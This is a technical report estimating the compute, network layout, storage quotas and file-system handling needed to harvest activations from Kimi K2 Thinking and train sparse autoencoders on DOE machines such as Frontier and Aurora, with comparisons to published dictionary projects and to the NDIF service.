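Choosing the strength of an edit takes repeated runs. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that editing some latents in DeepSeek R1, an earlier model with 671 billion parameters, had the intended effect at moderate strength. At higher strength, the model returned to its original behaviour, and at still higher strength it became incoherent. A researcher who tested only one high setting could wrongly conclude that the latent had no effect.

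### Why decode is slower

In prefill, a GPU reads a weight from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens. In decode, the model needs each new token before it can compute the next, so for a single prompt the GPUs must read all the active weights for every token. For Kimi K2 Thinking in BF16, that is about 63 GB per token. If each Frontier node holds consecutive whole layers, one prompt occupies one node at a time. The node's eight GPUs read at most a combined 12.8 TB per second, so reading the weights takes at least 5 milliseconds per token, which limits decoding to about 200 tokens a second. Real speeds will be well below that, because the GPUs must also merge their results twice in each layer.

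Processing many prompts together reduces the data read per token, but by less than in a dense model. If tokens were spread evenly across the experts, 48 prompts each generating one token would use about 64 per cent of the experts in every layer. The GPUs would read about 21 times as much data as they would for one prompt, while producing 48 times as many tokens. For steering experiments, a group should therefore run as many prompts and edit strengths together as memory allows.

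Saving activations during decoding need not slow text generation much. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) saved only the newest token's vectors at each step and analyzed them after the text was complete. On four NVIDIA A6000 GPUs, Llama 3.1 8B generated 20 to 25 tokens a second this way, compared with 0.6 using a method that ran the model again for each layer. They also report 21 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter version, but that figure deserves little weight because the table's caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measured results.

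### Which layout suits Frontier and Aurora

Kimi K2 Thinking in BF16 needs at least five Frontier nodes or four Aurora nodes, so some traffic has to cross the network between nodes. The amount depends on how the model is laid out across the GPUs. The estimates below are for prefill on Frontier, where a node's network connection peaks at 100 GB per second. They assume 64 billion operations per token (two for each active parameter) and that all experts are used equally. Node counts above the minimum let the experts or the 64 attention heads divide evenly over the GPUs.

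| Layout | Nodes | Network exchanges per token | Data each node sends per token | Rate per node at 5% / 30% of peak computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers on each node | 5 | 4 | 14 KB | 0.09 / 0.5 GB/s |
| Experts spread over nodes | 6 | 120 | 1.9 MB | 14 / 82 GB/s |
| Layers sliced over nodes | 8 | 122 | 3.1 MB | 29 / 176 GB/s |

Yuan and colleagues reached 5 per cent of peak with a large MoE model on Frontier. At that efficiency, the network could carry the traffic of any of these layouts. But if slices or experts were spread over nodes, the network would prevent the harvest from becoming much faster. Slicing layers over nodes would exceed the connection's limit well before 30 per cent of peak. Spreading experts over nodes would come close to the limit at 30 per cent, although sending only one copy of a token to each node, as Yuan and colleagues did, would cut the traffic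 by about two fifths.

Slicing over nodes doesn't help much with steering either. Eight nodes could read the weights for a token in about 0.6 milliseconds instead of 5, but the 122 merges would add 6 milliseconds if each took 50 microseconds over the network.

The best starting point is to put whole layers on each node and slice them only within it, as in *vLLM-Lens*. On Frontier, each node would hold 12 of the 60 MoE layers, and the small first layer, which has no experts, fits on the first node. The merges then use only the links inside the node. Even with the GPUs running at 30 per cent of peak, the merges would need about 22 GB per second from each GPU, and the slowest of those links peaks at 50 GB per second. On Aurora, four nodes could hold 12 stages of five MoE layers, with each stage sliced over four tiles. Vooturi and colleagues also kept each layer's experts within one node when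 they trained their large MoE model on Aurora.

Collecting activations from only one layer can save more memory and computing if the model stops at that layer. The residual stream at layer 31 doesn't depend on the 30 layers after it, so the software needn't run or load them. The packed INT4 weights up to that point take about 300 GB and would fit on a single Frontier node, provided the software can unpack them. In BF16 they take about 1 TB and need three nodes. The computing per token also falls by about half. Standard inference servers run the complete model, so a group would have to add the early stop itself. It would still need the whole model for steering.

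### A lens study at Argonne

Pettyjohn and colleagues used a different layout on an ALCF machine with four 40 GB A100s per node, probably Polaris. They spread the weights of Llama 3.3 70B over 96 GPUs on 24 nodes. Each GPU processed its own texts and fetched each layer's weights from the others when it needed them. The GPUs therefore exchanged weights rather than activations, and each held the complete activations for its own tokens. The team trained 482 lenses in about 360 node-hours.

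They also ran eight training steps with Llama 3.1 405B on 96 GPUs, enough to show that the code works at this size but not to produce finished lenses. These interpretability runs are larger than the Livermore group's work on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and they show that researchers can do such work at a DOE facility, at least on NVIDIA GPUs.

Borrowing weights could also work for collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. Each Frontier node would have to receive about 2 TB of weights for every batch, which takes 20 seconds at the connection's peak speed. A node running at 5 per cent of its peak compute speed needs over three and a half minutes to process a batch of 262,144 tokens, so the transfer would add only modestly to the total time. During decode, each round of new tokens would need its own 20-second transfer.

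### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who need only occasional access to a large model may not need to set up any of this. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that keeps open-weight models loaded and lets users read and change activations remotely. Northeastern University developed it with the national supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. It runs on that centre's Delta system, which has NVIDIA H200 and A40 GPUs, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Educational and research users need a US affiliation or a collaborator with one.

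Users write an experiment with nnsight on their own computer. nnsight turns it into a list of operations and sends it to the NDIF service, which passes the full list to every GPU that holds a slice of the model. Each GPU carries out the operations on its slice, and the first GPU collects the results (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). Several people can use the same loaded model because their edits apply only to their own requests.

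This saves users the loading time, which grows with the size of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested models of up to 66 billion parameters and found that patching through the service was faster than on their own node for models with 3 billion or more. The delay from sending data back and forth stayed roughly constant.

The largest model featured in *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, a version of NDIF's home page, is Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF's instructions for new users also mention DeepSeek R1 models, without giving their sizes. Even the full R1 has only 671 billion parameters, so a study of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion, would probably need another host.

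The service suits experiments that return small results, such as the change in a model's answer after an edit. It is weaker at large downloads. *eDIF* (2025), a report on a European pilot of the same idea, lists slow downloads of activations and interrupted runs as the pilot's main problems. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, Goodfire's 33 TB would take more than six days to transfer.

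The software behind NDIF is open source, and a DOE facility could install it alongside the inference services that now return only text. The facility would first have to make nnsight work with its fastest way of running large models. *vLLM-Lens* compared the available tools and reported that nnsight's vLLM mode worked with only one vLLM release and could not divide a model into pipeline stages, the layout that best suits Frontier and Aurora.

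## How much computing does a sparse dictionary need, and how much do the machines supply?

Collecting 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking and training a dictionary of moderate size on them would take about 400 node-hours on Frontier, if the GPUs ran at a tenth of their peak speed. A node-hour is one node used for one hour, and the whole machine supplies 400 of them in under three minutes. Only much larger projects, such as training very wide dictionaries for every layer, would occupy a large part of Frontier for days. Recent studies cast doubt on how much better those dictionaries would be.

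### Two formulas for the cost

For every token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. That makes two operations per parameter:

operations to harvest ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Moonshot AI says Kimi K2 Thinking has 32 billion active parameters. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which now covers models from 2026, lists the same number for that model's successor, Kimi K2.5. Processing Goodfire's 3 billion tokens therefore took about 2 × 32 billion × 3 billion, or 1.9 × 10²⁰, operations.

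The formula omits the part of the attention step that compares each token with earlier ones, and this part grows with the length of the text. If Kimi's attention heads are the same size as those of DeepSeek V3, the comparisons add about 8 per cent to the formula's estimate for texts of 4,096 tokens and over 60 per cent for texts of 32,768 tokens. A harvest from long reasoning transcripts would therefore need noticeably more computing than one from short web pages.

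An SAE has two matrices, and multiplying one activation by either of them takes 2 × hidden width × latents operations. Training involves up to six multiplications of this size. The encoder and the decoder each need one to process the activation, and the rest compute the corrections to the matrices. If the code doesn't take advantage of sparsity, the total is:

operations to train ≈ 12 × hidden width × latents × tokens

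Kimi's hidden width is 7,168, so training an SAE with 131,072 latents once on each of the 3 billion activations takes 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a fifth as many as the harvest. Training one with 16.8 million latents takes 4.3 × 10²¹, more than 20 times as many as the harvest. Training and harvesting take the same number of operations at about 740,000 latents, regardless of the number of tokens.

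Wide SAEs can need considerably less computing than the second formula suggests. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse kernels that OpenAI wrote to skip the inactive latents in every multiplication except the encoder's first one. In theory, this reduces the computing by a factor of up to six.

### Node-hours on Frontier and Aurora

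A Frontier node running at its peak of 1.53 petaflops would complete 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. The table shows the node-hours for each job at 10 and 30 per cent of peak, using the dense formula for the SAEs and a peak of about 5 petaflops for an Aurora node.

| Job (3 billion tokens) | Operations | Frontier node-hours, 10% / 30% | Aurora node-hours, 10% / 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 350 / 120 | 110 / 36 |
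| Harvest from Kimi K3 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1,100 / 380 | 350 / 120 |
| SAE with 131,072 latents | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 61 / 20 | 19 / 6 |
| SAE with 16.8 million latents | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 7,800 / 2,600 | 2,400 / 800 |

Ten per cent is the better guess for a harvest, and even that may be optimistic. Yuan and colleagues reached only about 5 per cent when they trained a similar MoE model on Frontier, and at that rate the Kimi K2 Thinking harvest would take 700 node-hours. SAE training should come closer to 30 per cent, because it consists mostly of large, regular matrix multiplications.

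Harvesting activations from Kimi K3 takes about three times as much computing because it has 104 billion active parameters. The computing needed should rise less steeply with text length, though, because 69 of the model's 93 layers use a form of attention that keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The hidden width is the same as in the older model, so training an SAE of a given size takes the same amount of computing.

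Memory determines how many nodes the training needs. An SAE with 16.8 million latents has about 240 billion parameters. Adam, the usual training algorithm, needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 3.8 TB in total, which would nearly fill the GPU memory of eight Frontier nodes. Gao and colleagues split OpenAI's largest SAE into 512 slices. No GPU held all the latents, so the GPUs had to exchange their largest activations to find the k largest overall. They used batches of 131,072 tokens so that each exchange covered many tokens.

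An SAE with 131,072 latents needs about 30 GB of memory and fits on half of one Frontier GPU card. A group could train eight on a single node, for different layers or from different random starting points, and the GPUs would not have to communicate.

### What the same harvest costs to rent

Goodfire's harvest took about 60 node-hours. Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens a second, which required about 0.9 petaflops. The company hasn't named the GPUs, but if they were NVIDIA H100s, which peak at about one petaflop each, they ran at 11 per cent of peak. In that case, 10 per cent is a realistic target even for a specialist company's optimized code.

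A Frontier node running at 10 per cent of its peak would process about 2,400 tokens a second, roughly a sixth of Goodfire's speed. Fifty Frontier nodes, running ten copies of the model in BF16, would finish in about seven hours.

Goodfire hasn't published what it paid either. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $5 per GPU-hour, its 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,000 to $2,400. Training an SAE with 16.8 million latents densely would take about 4,000 H100-hours at 30 per cent of peak, or $8,000 to $20,000. A group with modest funding could pay for either job, and renting would spare it most of the work of moving its software to AMD or Intel GPUs. Free DOE computing therefore matters little for a single harvest, but it matters more to a group that expects to repeat the harvest many times or to train dictionaries on the scale of the largest published projects.

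### The budgets of published dictionaries

OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE, from June 2024, probably took more computing to train than any other single SAE with a published token count. It had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's hidden width. If the width is 12,288, as in GPT-3, dense training would have taken 9.9 × 10²² operations, and OpenAI's sparse kernels could have reduced that to as little as 1.7 × 10²².

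Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, from May 2024, had 34 million latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, gives two guesses at Sonnet's hidden width, about 8,200 and 12,000. At those widths, dense training would take 3 to 5 × 10²¹ operations per billion tokens.

Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that Gemma Scope, a set of hundreds of SAEs released in July 2024, used about 15 per cent of the computing that went into training Gemma 2 9B. If that model trained on 8 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, Gemma Scope used about 6.5 × 10²² operations. Applying the SAE formula once to every size listed in *gemma scope*, a copy of Google's table of the release, gives only 1.2 × 10²². Google trained several versions of many SAEs with different levels of sparsity, which probably explains much of the gap. A group that budgets for one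 training run per dictionary will probably need several times that amount.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and said it was, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total. Training takes about six operations per dictionary parameter per token. If each dictionary was trained on 4 to 8 billion tokens, as in the first Gemma Scope, training them all took 2.4 to 4.8 × 10²² operations. The true figure may be several times higher, for the reason given earlier.

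The remaining projects are smaller or harder to estimate. Llama Scope, from October 2024, has 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, specifies layer 50 for the 70B model and an average of 121 active latents per token, but gives no token count or SAE width. For these SAEs and Goodfire's later ones for DeepSeek R1, only the computing needed for the harvest can be estimated.

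| Project | Date | Operations | Frontier node-hours, 10% / 30% | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | June 2024 | 9.9 × 10²² (dense) | 180,000 / 60,000 | inferred; hidden width assumed |
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | 6.5 × 10²² | 120,000 / 39,000 | published share of Gemma 2's training |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | 2.4–4.8 × 10²² | 44,000–87,000 / 15,000–29,000 | inferred; tokens assumed |
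| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 3–5 × 10²¹ per billion tokens | 6,000–9,000 / 2,000–3,000 | inferred; hidden width guessed |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | 1.0 × 10²¹ per billion tokens | 1,900 / 620 | inferred |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | January 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ per billion tokens | 250 / 85 | inferred; harvest only |
| Goodfire, DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ per billion tokens | 130 / 45 | inferred; harvest only |
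| Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking | 2026 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 350 / 120 | inferred; harvest only |

All of Frontier supplies about 237,000 node-hours a day, so at 10 per cent of peak it could have done Gemma Scope's computing in half a day. Renting H100s for the same work would cost roughly $120,000 to $900,000, depending on the rental price and how efficiently the chips run. A DOE award of this size would be worth a good deal to a university or non-profit group.

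No published SAE project from 2026 appears to be larger. Goodfire studied Kimi K2 Thinking, which is a bigger model than Google's, but collected less than a tenth as many tokens as OpenAI did. Much of the year's published research is instead about how to get good dictionaries from less data.

### Campaigns that would use a large share of Frontier

Some research questions require many dictionaries. To follow a concept through the model, researchers need one for every layer. To find out whether a latent reflects the model or an accident of training, they need several SAEs trained from different random starting values (seeds). To study when a concept first appears, they need dictionaries for several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

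A cross-layer transcoder is a more ambitious project than any of these. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward step's output from that step's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers use it to trace how one concept leads to another across the whole model.

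Kimi K2 Thinking has 61 layers, so a latent in the first layer needs 61 output directions, one in the second needs 60, and so on. That makes 1,891 sets of output directions, compared with 61 for separate SAEs. With 131,072 latents per layer, the transcoder would have about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than Kimi. Training it would take about 29 TB of memory, which would require at least 58 Frontier nodes.

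All the estimates below assume 3 billion tokens. Only the checkpoint study includes the harvest, because the others can reuse a single one.

| Campaign on Kimi K2 Thinking | Operations | Frontier node-hours, 10% / 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs with 131,072 latents for all 61 layers | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 3,700 / 1,200 |
| The same with ten seeds | 2.1 × 10²² | 37,000 / 12,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 131,072 latents per layer | 3.3 × 10²² | 60,000 / 20,000 |
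| SAEs for all layers at 20 checkpoints | 4.5 × 10²² | 82,000 / 27,000 |
| SAEs with 16.8 million latents for all 61 layers | 2.6 × 10²³ | 480,000 / 160,000 |

Training the very wide SAEs would occupy all of Frontier for two days at 10 per cent of peak, and the transcoder would occupy a thousand nodes for two and a half days. Both estimates assume no sparse kernels. Sparse kernels could cut the transcoder's computing by far more than a factor of six, because 97 per cent of its parameters are in the decoders, but they wouldn't reduce the memory needed for the parameters.

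*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, but the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder for Kimi would be new in scale, and it is the best example of an interpretability project that needs a machine like Frontier. The checkpoint study has a more basic problem, since developers of the largest open-weight models rarely release intermediate checkpoints.

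### Does more computing buy better dictionaries?

OpenAI's results are the main argument for training larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they added latents and computing, and that larger SAEs generally did better on their other measures. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, which suggests that a trillion-parameter model might need a very wide dictionary.

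Wider SAEs also need more tokens before they stop improving. For GPT-4, the tokens needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so doubling the latents multiplied the total computing by about three. If 3 billion tokens were enough for 131,072 latents on Kimi, 16.8 million latents would need about 70 billion tokens and, with dense training, about 180,000 Frontier node-hours at 10 per cent of peak. OpenAI ran short of computing and stopped training its 16-million-latent SAE before it converged.

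Even that SAE lost much of what GPT-4 could do. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing. The SAE scored 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, but zeroing them does so much harm that almost any SAE scores well.

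Extra latents can also go unused. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were still in use after training. OpenAI reduced the share of unused, or "dead", latents to 7 per cent with a better starting point and an extra term in the loss, which added only about 10 per cent to the computing.

#### How many tokens are enough?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference versions trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 25 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference versions. Scores on tests of whether a single latent could identify a known concept also changed little, and several other scores rose or fell without a clear trend.

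The latents took more data to stabilise than the reconstructions did. The researchers paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE and counted a match only if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 per cent of latents matched after 5 million activations, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. A group that wants to make claims about particular latents, such as one for deception, therefore has more reason to collect extra data than a group that only needs good reconstructions.

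Still, more data may not bring the match close to 100 per cent. Paulo and Belrose found earlier that SAEs trained on identical data from Llama 3 8B, but with different seeds, shared only about 30 per cent of their latents. A group could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the seed by training a second SAE on the same activations. For Kimi, a second SAE with 131,072 latents would take about 60 node-hours, much less than another harvest.

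The largest SAEs in this study had about 65,000 latents, so its results may not carry over to Kimi. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens are enough for useful SAEs on smaller models but that Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. Its post doesn't include a test of that claim. A group could run one with little computing, because harvesting 50 million tokens from Kimi would take about six Frontier node-hours at 10 per cent of peak.

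#### Problems that scale doesn't fix

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identified a cause of unstable latents that has little to do with the amount of computing. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values, which can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variation along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction from many combinations of latents, and each training run finds a different combination.

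These latents dominate rankings of importance because removing one badly disrupts the reconstruction. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents, depending on the model, had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Researchers who study the top of such a ranking would mostly be studying artifacts of a single training run.

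The same direction inflates the usual measure of reconstruction. If it accounts for 99 per cent of the variation, an SAE that rebuilds it perfectly but misses 30 per cent of everything else has a reported error of only 0.3 per cent. Delisle and Tan found an even larger gap in Qwen 2.5 7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variation but missed a third of what lay outside the main direction.

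Doubling the number of latents in GPT-2's SAE didn't help, but removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards did, with almost no drawback. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from between 4 and 40 per cent to between 73 and nearly 100 per cent. The two Gemma models had little of the problem before the change. Nobody has published this measurement for Kimi, but a group could make it on 50,000 activations, the number Delisle and Tan used, before it uses thousands of node-hours on training.

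The correction stabilized the most important latents, but only 44 to 68 per cent of the dictionary as a whole recurred. It was tested only on small SAEs, with four latents for each entry in the activation.

A better training method may help more than a bigger machine. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that adjusts the latents over several rounds, so that latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the same activation. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, this method needed about 6 million tokens to match a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion, in a test of how well single latents detect known concepts. But each token takes more computation. If each round multiplies by the full dictionary twice, ten rounds take over three times as much computation as a whole training step for a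 standard SAE.

One type of standard SAE in the same study, trained on only 50 million tokens, scored 77.4 per cent on that test, about the same as Gemma Scope's SAEs. Going from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, a 32-fold increase in computing, improved the standard SAEs by only about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for the new method. These results come from a single layer of a small model, but they suggest that a group would gain little by using a large award to train wider versions of ordinary SAEs.

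#### The comparison with simple probes

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe learns a single direction from labelled activations. The probes also worked on kinds of prompts absent from their training data, where classifiers built from a few SAE latents did much worse. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

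Other researchers, including Peng and colleagues later that year, replied that detecting a known concept is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect that the concept matters, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to label. Google DeepMind also kept working on SAEs. Several members of the same team worked on Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues present as a response to a surge of research using SAEs to trace how models reach their answers.

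I find the reply convincing for exploratory work, but not for a group that wants to detect one known behaviour. To train a probe on 10,000 labelled prompts of 500 tokens each, the group would need to run only 5 million tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking, which would take about 0.6 Frontier node-hours at 10 per cent of peak. Such a group should train the probe first, and train a dictionary only if the probe leaves a question that a dictionary could answer.

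## Where can the activations be stored?

Activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking fit in the space that Frontier gives each project by default. Frontier's file system could easily hold activations from all 61 layers, but the project would need special permission to store them. On Aurora, a group would have to request extra space even for one layer. Both sites also have rules under which they could delete a data set that the group still needs.

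### Bytes per token

The size of a harvest is a simple product:

bytes = layers saved × hidden width × bytes per value × tokens

Kimi K2 Thinking has a hidden width of 7,168, so saving one residual-stream vector per layer in BF16 takes 14,336 bytes per token for one layer and about 0.87 MB per token for all 61. The table shows the uncompressed totals for 3 billion tokens.

| Model | One layer | All layers |
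|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43 TB | 2.6 PB |
| Kimi K3 | 43 TB | 4.0 PB |
| GLM-5.3 | 37 TB | 2.9 PB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98 TB | 12.4 PB |

Goodfire compressed the activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking to 33 TB. If the other layers compress as well, the activations from all 61 would take about 2 PB.

Google DeepMind stored far more for Gemma Scope. According to *gemma scope*, 8 billion tokens took about 100 TiB for one recording site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the whole project took about 17 PiB (19 PB). Gemma 2 9B is half as wide as Kimi, so these figures imply about four bytes per value. Storing the activations in BF16, which uses two bytes per value, would have halved the total.

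The largest model in Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B, has 62 layers with a width of 5,376. Storing its residual stream activations alone for 8 billion tokens, at four bytes per value, would take about 10.7 PB. Google may have used a smaller number format or fewer tokens, but the project also covered four smaller models and other recording sites.

### Space and deletion on Frontier

Orion, Frontier's parallel file system, has 679 PB of usable space according to OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*. Activations from all 61 layers would take up less than half a per cent of it. *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems* (Frenza, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) gives 593 PB for Orion's hard disks. The difference is probably mostly because one source uses decimal units and the other binary, since their figures for Orion's flash storage differ by nearly the same ratio.

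Each project has three kinds of work area on Orion: one private to each member, one for the project team, and one that other users of the system can read. Each has a default quota of 50 TB. Uncompressed activations from one layer of Kimi fit in a single area, but adding a second layer would exceed the quota.

OLCF treats these quotas as adjustable. When projects apply, they state the most storage they expect to need, and they can ask the help desk for more later. Storing activations from all 61 layers would take 52 times the default quota, so a group should include that figure in its application rather than wait until it is ready to collect them.

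OLCF deletes files that nobody has read or changed for 90 days. Reading a file restarts the 90-day period for that file only. If a group saves activations in January and trains on only half the files in March, OLCF can delete the other half in April. Groups can request a temporary exemption. OLCF does not back up the work areas, so a group also needs a second copy of anything it can't readily recompute.

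Kronos, the facility's archive, is the obvious place for that copy. It keeps data on disk and automatically copies files of up to 45 TB to tape. Each project gets 200 TB by default, which is enough for six compressed single-layer harvests or a tenth of a compressed harvest of all layers. OLCF can raise this quota too.

Frontier's compute nodes can't read the Kronos archive directly, so users have to copy the data back to Orion before training. OLCF keeps a project's archived data for only 90 days after the project ends. It shut down its previous archive in January 2025 and can no longer retrieve anything users left there.

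### Can the disks keep up?

At Goodfire's speed, a node produces 0.2 GB of activations per second for one layer, or 12 GB per second for all 61. A Frontier node running at a tenth of its peak would produce 0.03 GB per second for one layer, or 2.1 GB per second for all 61.

Each Frontier node has two 1.92 TB flash drives. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists a peak write speed of 2 GB per second, probably for each drive, since its total of more than 35 TB per second for the whole machine works out to roughly 3.6 GB per second per node. The drives could therefore keep up with activations from all 61 layers at Frontier's estimated pace, but not at Goodfire's, and they would fill up in half an hour. With one layer, they would take about 31 hours to fill. Users have to request the drives when they submit a job and copy their data elsewhere before the job ends.

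Writing directly to Orion is simpler. Saving all 61 layers in a seven-hour harvest on 50 nodes would mean writing about 105 GB per second in total, and saving one layer would mean writing under 2 GB per second. Orion's hard disks can take 4.6 TB per second at peak. Each node's share would also be far below the 100 GB per second its network connection can carry. Storage quotas are therefore a tighter limit than speed, if the group organizes its files well.

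### Why millions of small files are slow

Orion runs the Lustre file system. Its metadata servers hold each file's name, permissions and location, while the contents are on storage targets, which are groups of drives attached to other servers. A program gets a file's location from a metadata server, then reads the contents directly from the targets. Orion has 1,350 targets, so many nodes can read different data at the same time.

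Frenza and colleagues describe Orion's default file layout. The first 256 KB of a file goes on the metadata servers' flash drives, the next part, up to 8 MB, on a flash target, and the part from 8 MB to 128 GB on a single hard-disk target. Lustre spreads anything beyond 128 GB over eight hard-disk targets. A 16 GB file is therefore almost entirely on one target, but a collection of such files uses many. OLCF advises users not to change this layout for files under 512 GB.

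Suppose a group instead saves one file for each text of 1,000 tokens. The harvest produces 3 million files of 14 MB each, and a program has to look up, open and lock each one before reading its data. Spreading the files over more disks doesn't remove this work, and Orion keeps each project's directory on a single metadata target, which receives all these requests. One file per token would be worse, because 3 billion files of 14 KB would be stored entirely on the metadata servers' drives.

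Google DeepMind stored activations in files, or shards, of 10 to 20 GiB. With 16 GB shards, the uncompressed activations from one layer of Kimi fill about 2,700 files, and those from all 61 layers fill about 164,000. Each process should write its own shards, because processes that append to the same file must wait for one another's locks. OLCF also warns against having many processes create files in one directory at once, so a large harvest should spread its shards across several directories.

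### Reading the vectors in random order

An SAE should see tokens from many different texts in each training batch, because neighbouring tokens often have similar activations. Fetching 3 billion vectors one at a time from random places on hard disks would be extremely slow. A group can get nearly the same mixture while still reading large blocks:

1. During the harvest, each process collects vectors from many texts in memory, shuffles them and writes them to a shard. It also records the text and position of each vector.
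2. During training, the program picks several dozen shards at random and reads a block of several megabytes from each into a pool in the node's ordinary memory. A 200 GB pool holds about 14 million of Kimi's vectors.
3. The program draws training batches at random from the pool and replaces the used vectors with the next blocks from the shards.

Google DeepMind found that training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B stalled unless it received more than 1 GiB of data per second. The company set up servers that each read one slice of the data and sent it to all the SAEs training on the same layer, so the disks delivered each vector only once.

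Wide SAEs need less data per second because they do more arithmetic on each vector. With BF16 activations and dense training, the hidden width cancels out:

bytes read per second = operations per second / (6 × latents)

A Frontier node running at 30 per cent of peak performs about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it trained eight SAEs of 131,072 latents, each on a different layer, it would read about 0.6 GB per second. If all eight trained on the same layer, they could share one stream of 0.07 GB per second. SAEs with 16,384 latents would need eight times these rates. Orion can supply any of these rates to many nodes at once, so a group doesn't have to copy the data to the nodes' own drives first.

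### Aurora's two file systems

Flare, Aurora's Lustre file system, has 91 PB of space and a theoretical peak speed of 650 GB per second, according to ALCF (2025). The activations from one layer of Kimi would fit easily. Those from all 61 layers would take up about 3 per cent of the space, and writing them in seven hours would use about a sixth of the peak speed, which might noticeably slow file access for other users.

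ALCF's *Data Policy* sets a default quota of 1 TB and 1 million files per project, which is much smaller than Frontier's. That is enough to store activations from one layer of Kimi for only 70 million tokens. ALCF negotiates larger quotas case by case. A group needs to arrange one before collecting activations, because a job that reaches the hard limit fails while writing its output.

Flare has no 90-day deletion rule for active projects. However, ALCF reduces the quota of projects that have used less than half their space after six months, which could affect a group that requests 2.6 PB and spends its first half-year porting software. When a project ends, its members can no longer write data, and 180 days later they lose access to the directory. ALCF doesn't back up Flare, but users can copy data to tape, where the facility keeps it for two years.

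Aurora also has DAOS, an object store built from flash drives. *Distributed Asynchronous Object Storage (DAOS) on Aurora* (Velusamy, 2025) lists 1,024 servers with 230 PB of space and more than 25 TB per second of bandwidth, about 40 times Flare's peak. DAOS has no central metadata server and doesn't lock files, so it handles many small reads much better than Lustre. A group might be able to fetch activations in random order without the pool, though it should test this before redesigning its training program around it.

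Users get space on DAOS by emailing ALCF, and ALCF's *DAOS Architecture* describes requests of 100 TB or more as typical. Programs can use DAOS like an ordinary directory or through a PyTorch data loader. In the recommended setup, DAOS stores three extra blocks for every 16 blocks of data, so the data survives the loss of up to three servers. With the extra blocks included, uncompressed activations from one layer of Kimi would take about 51 TB.

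The full system has been slow to reach users. In May 2025 they had access to 128 servers, an eighth of the total. Together these could read about 5 TB per second and write 4.5 (ALCF, 2025), which is still much faster than Flare.

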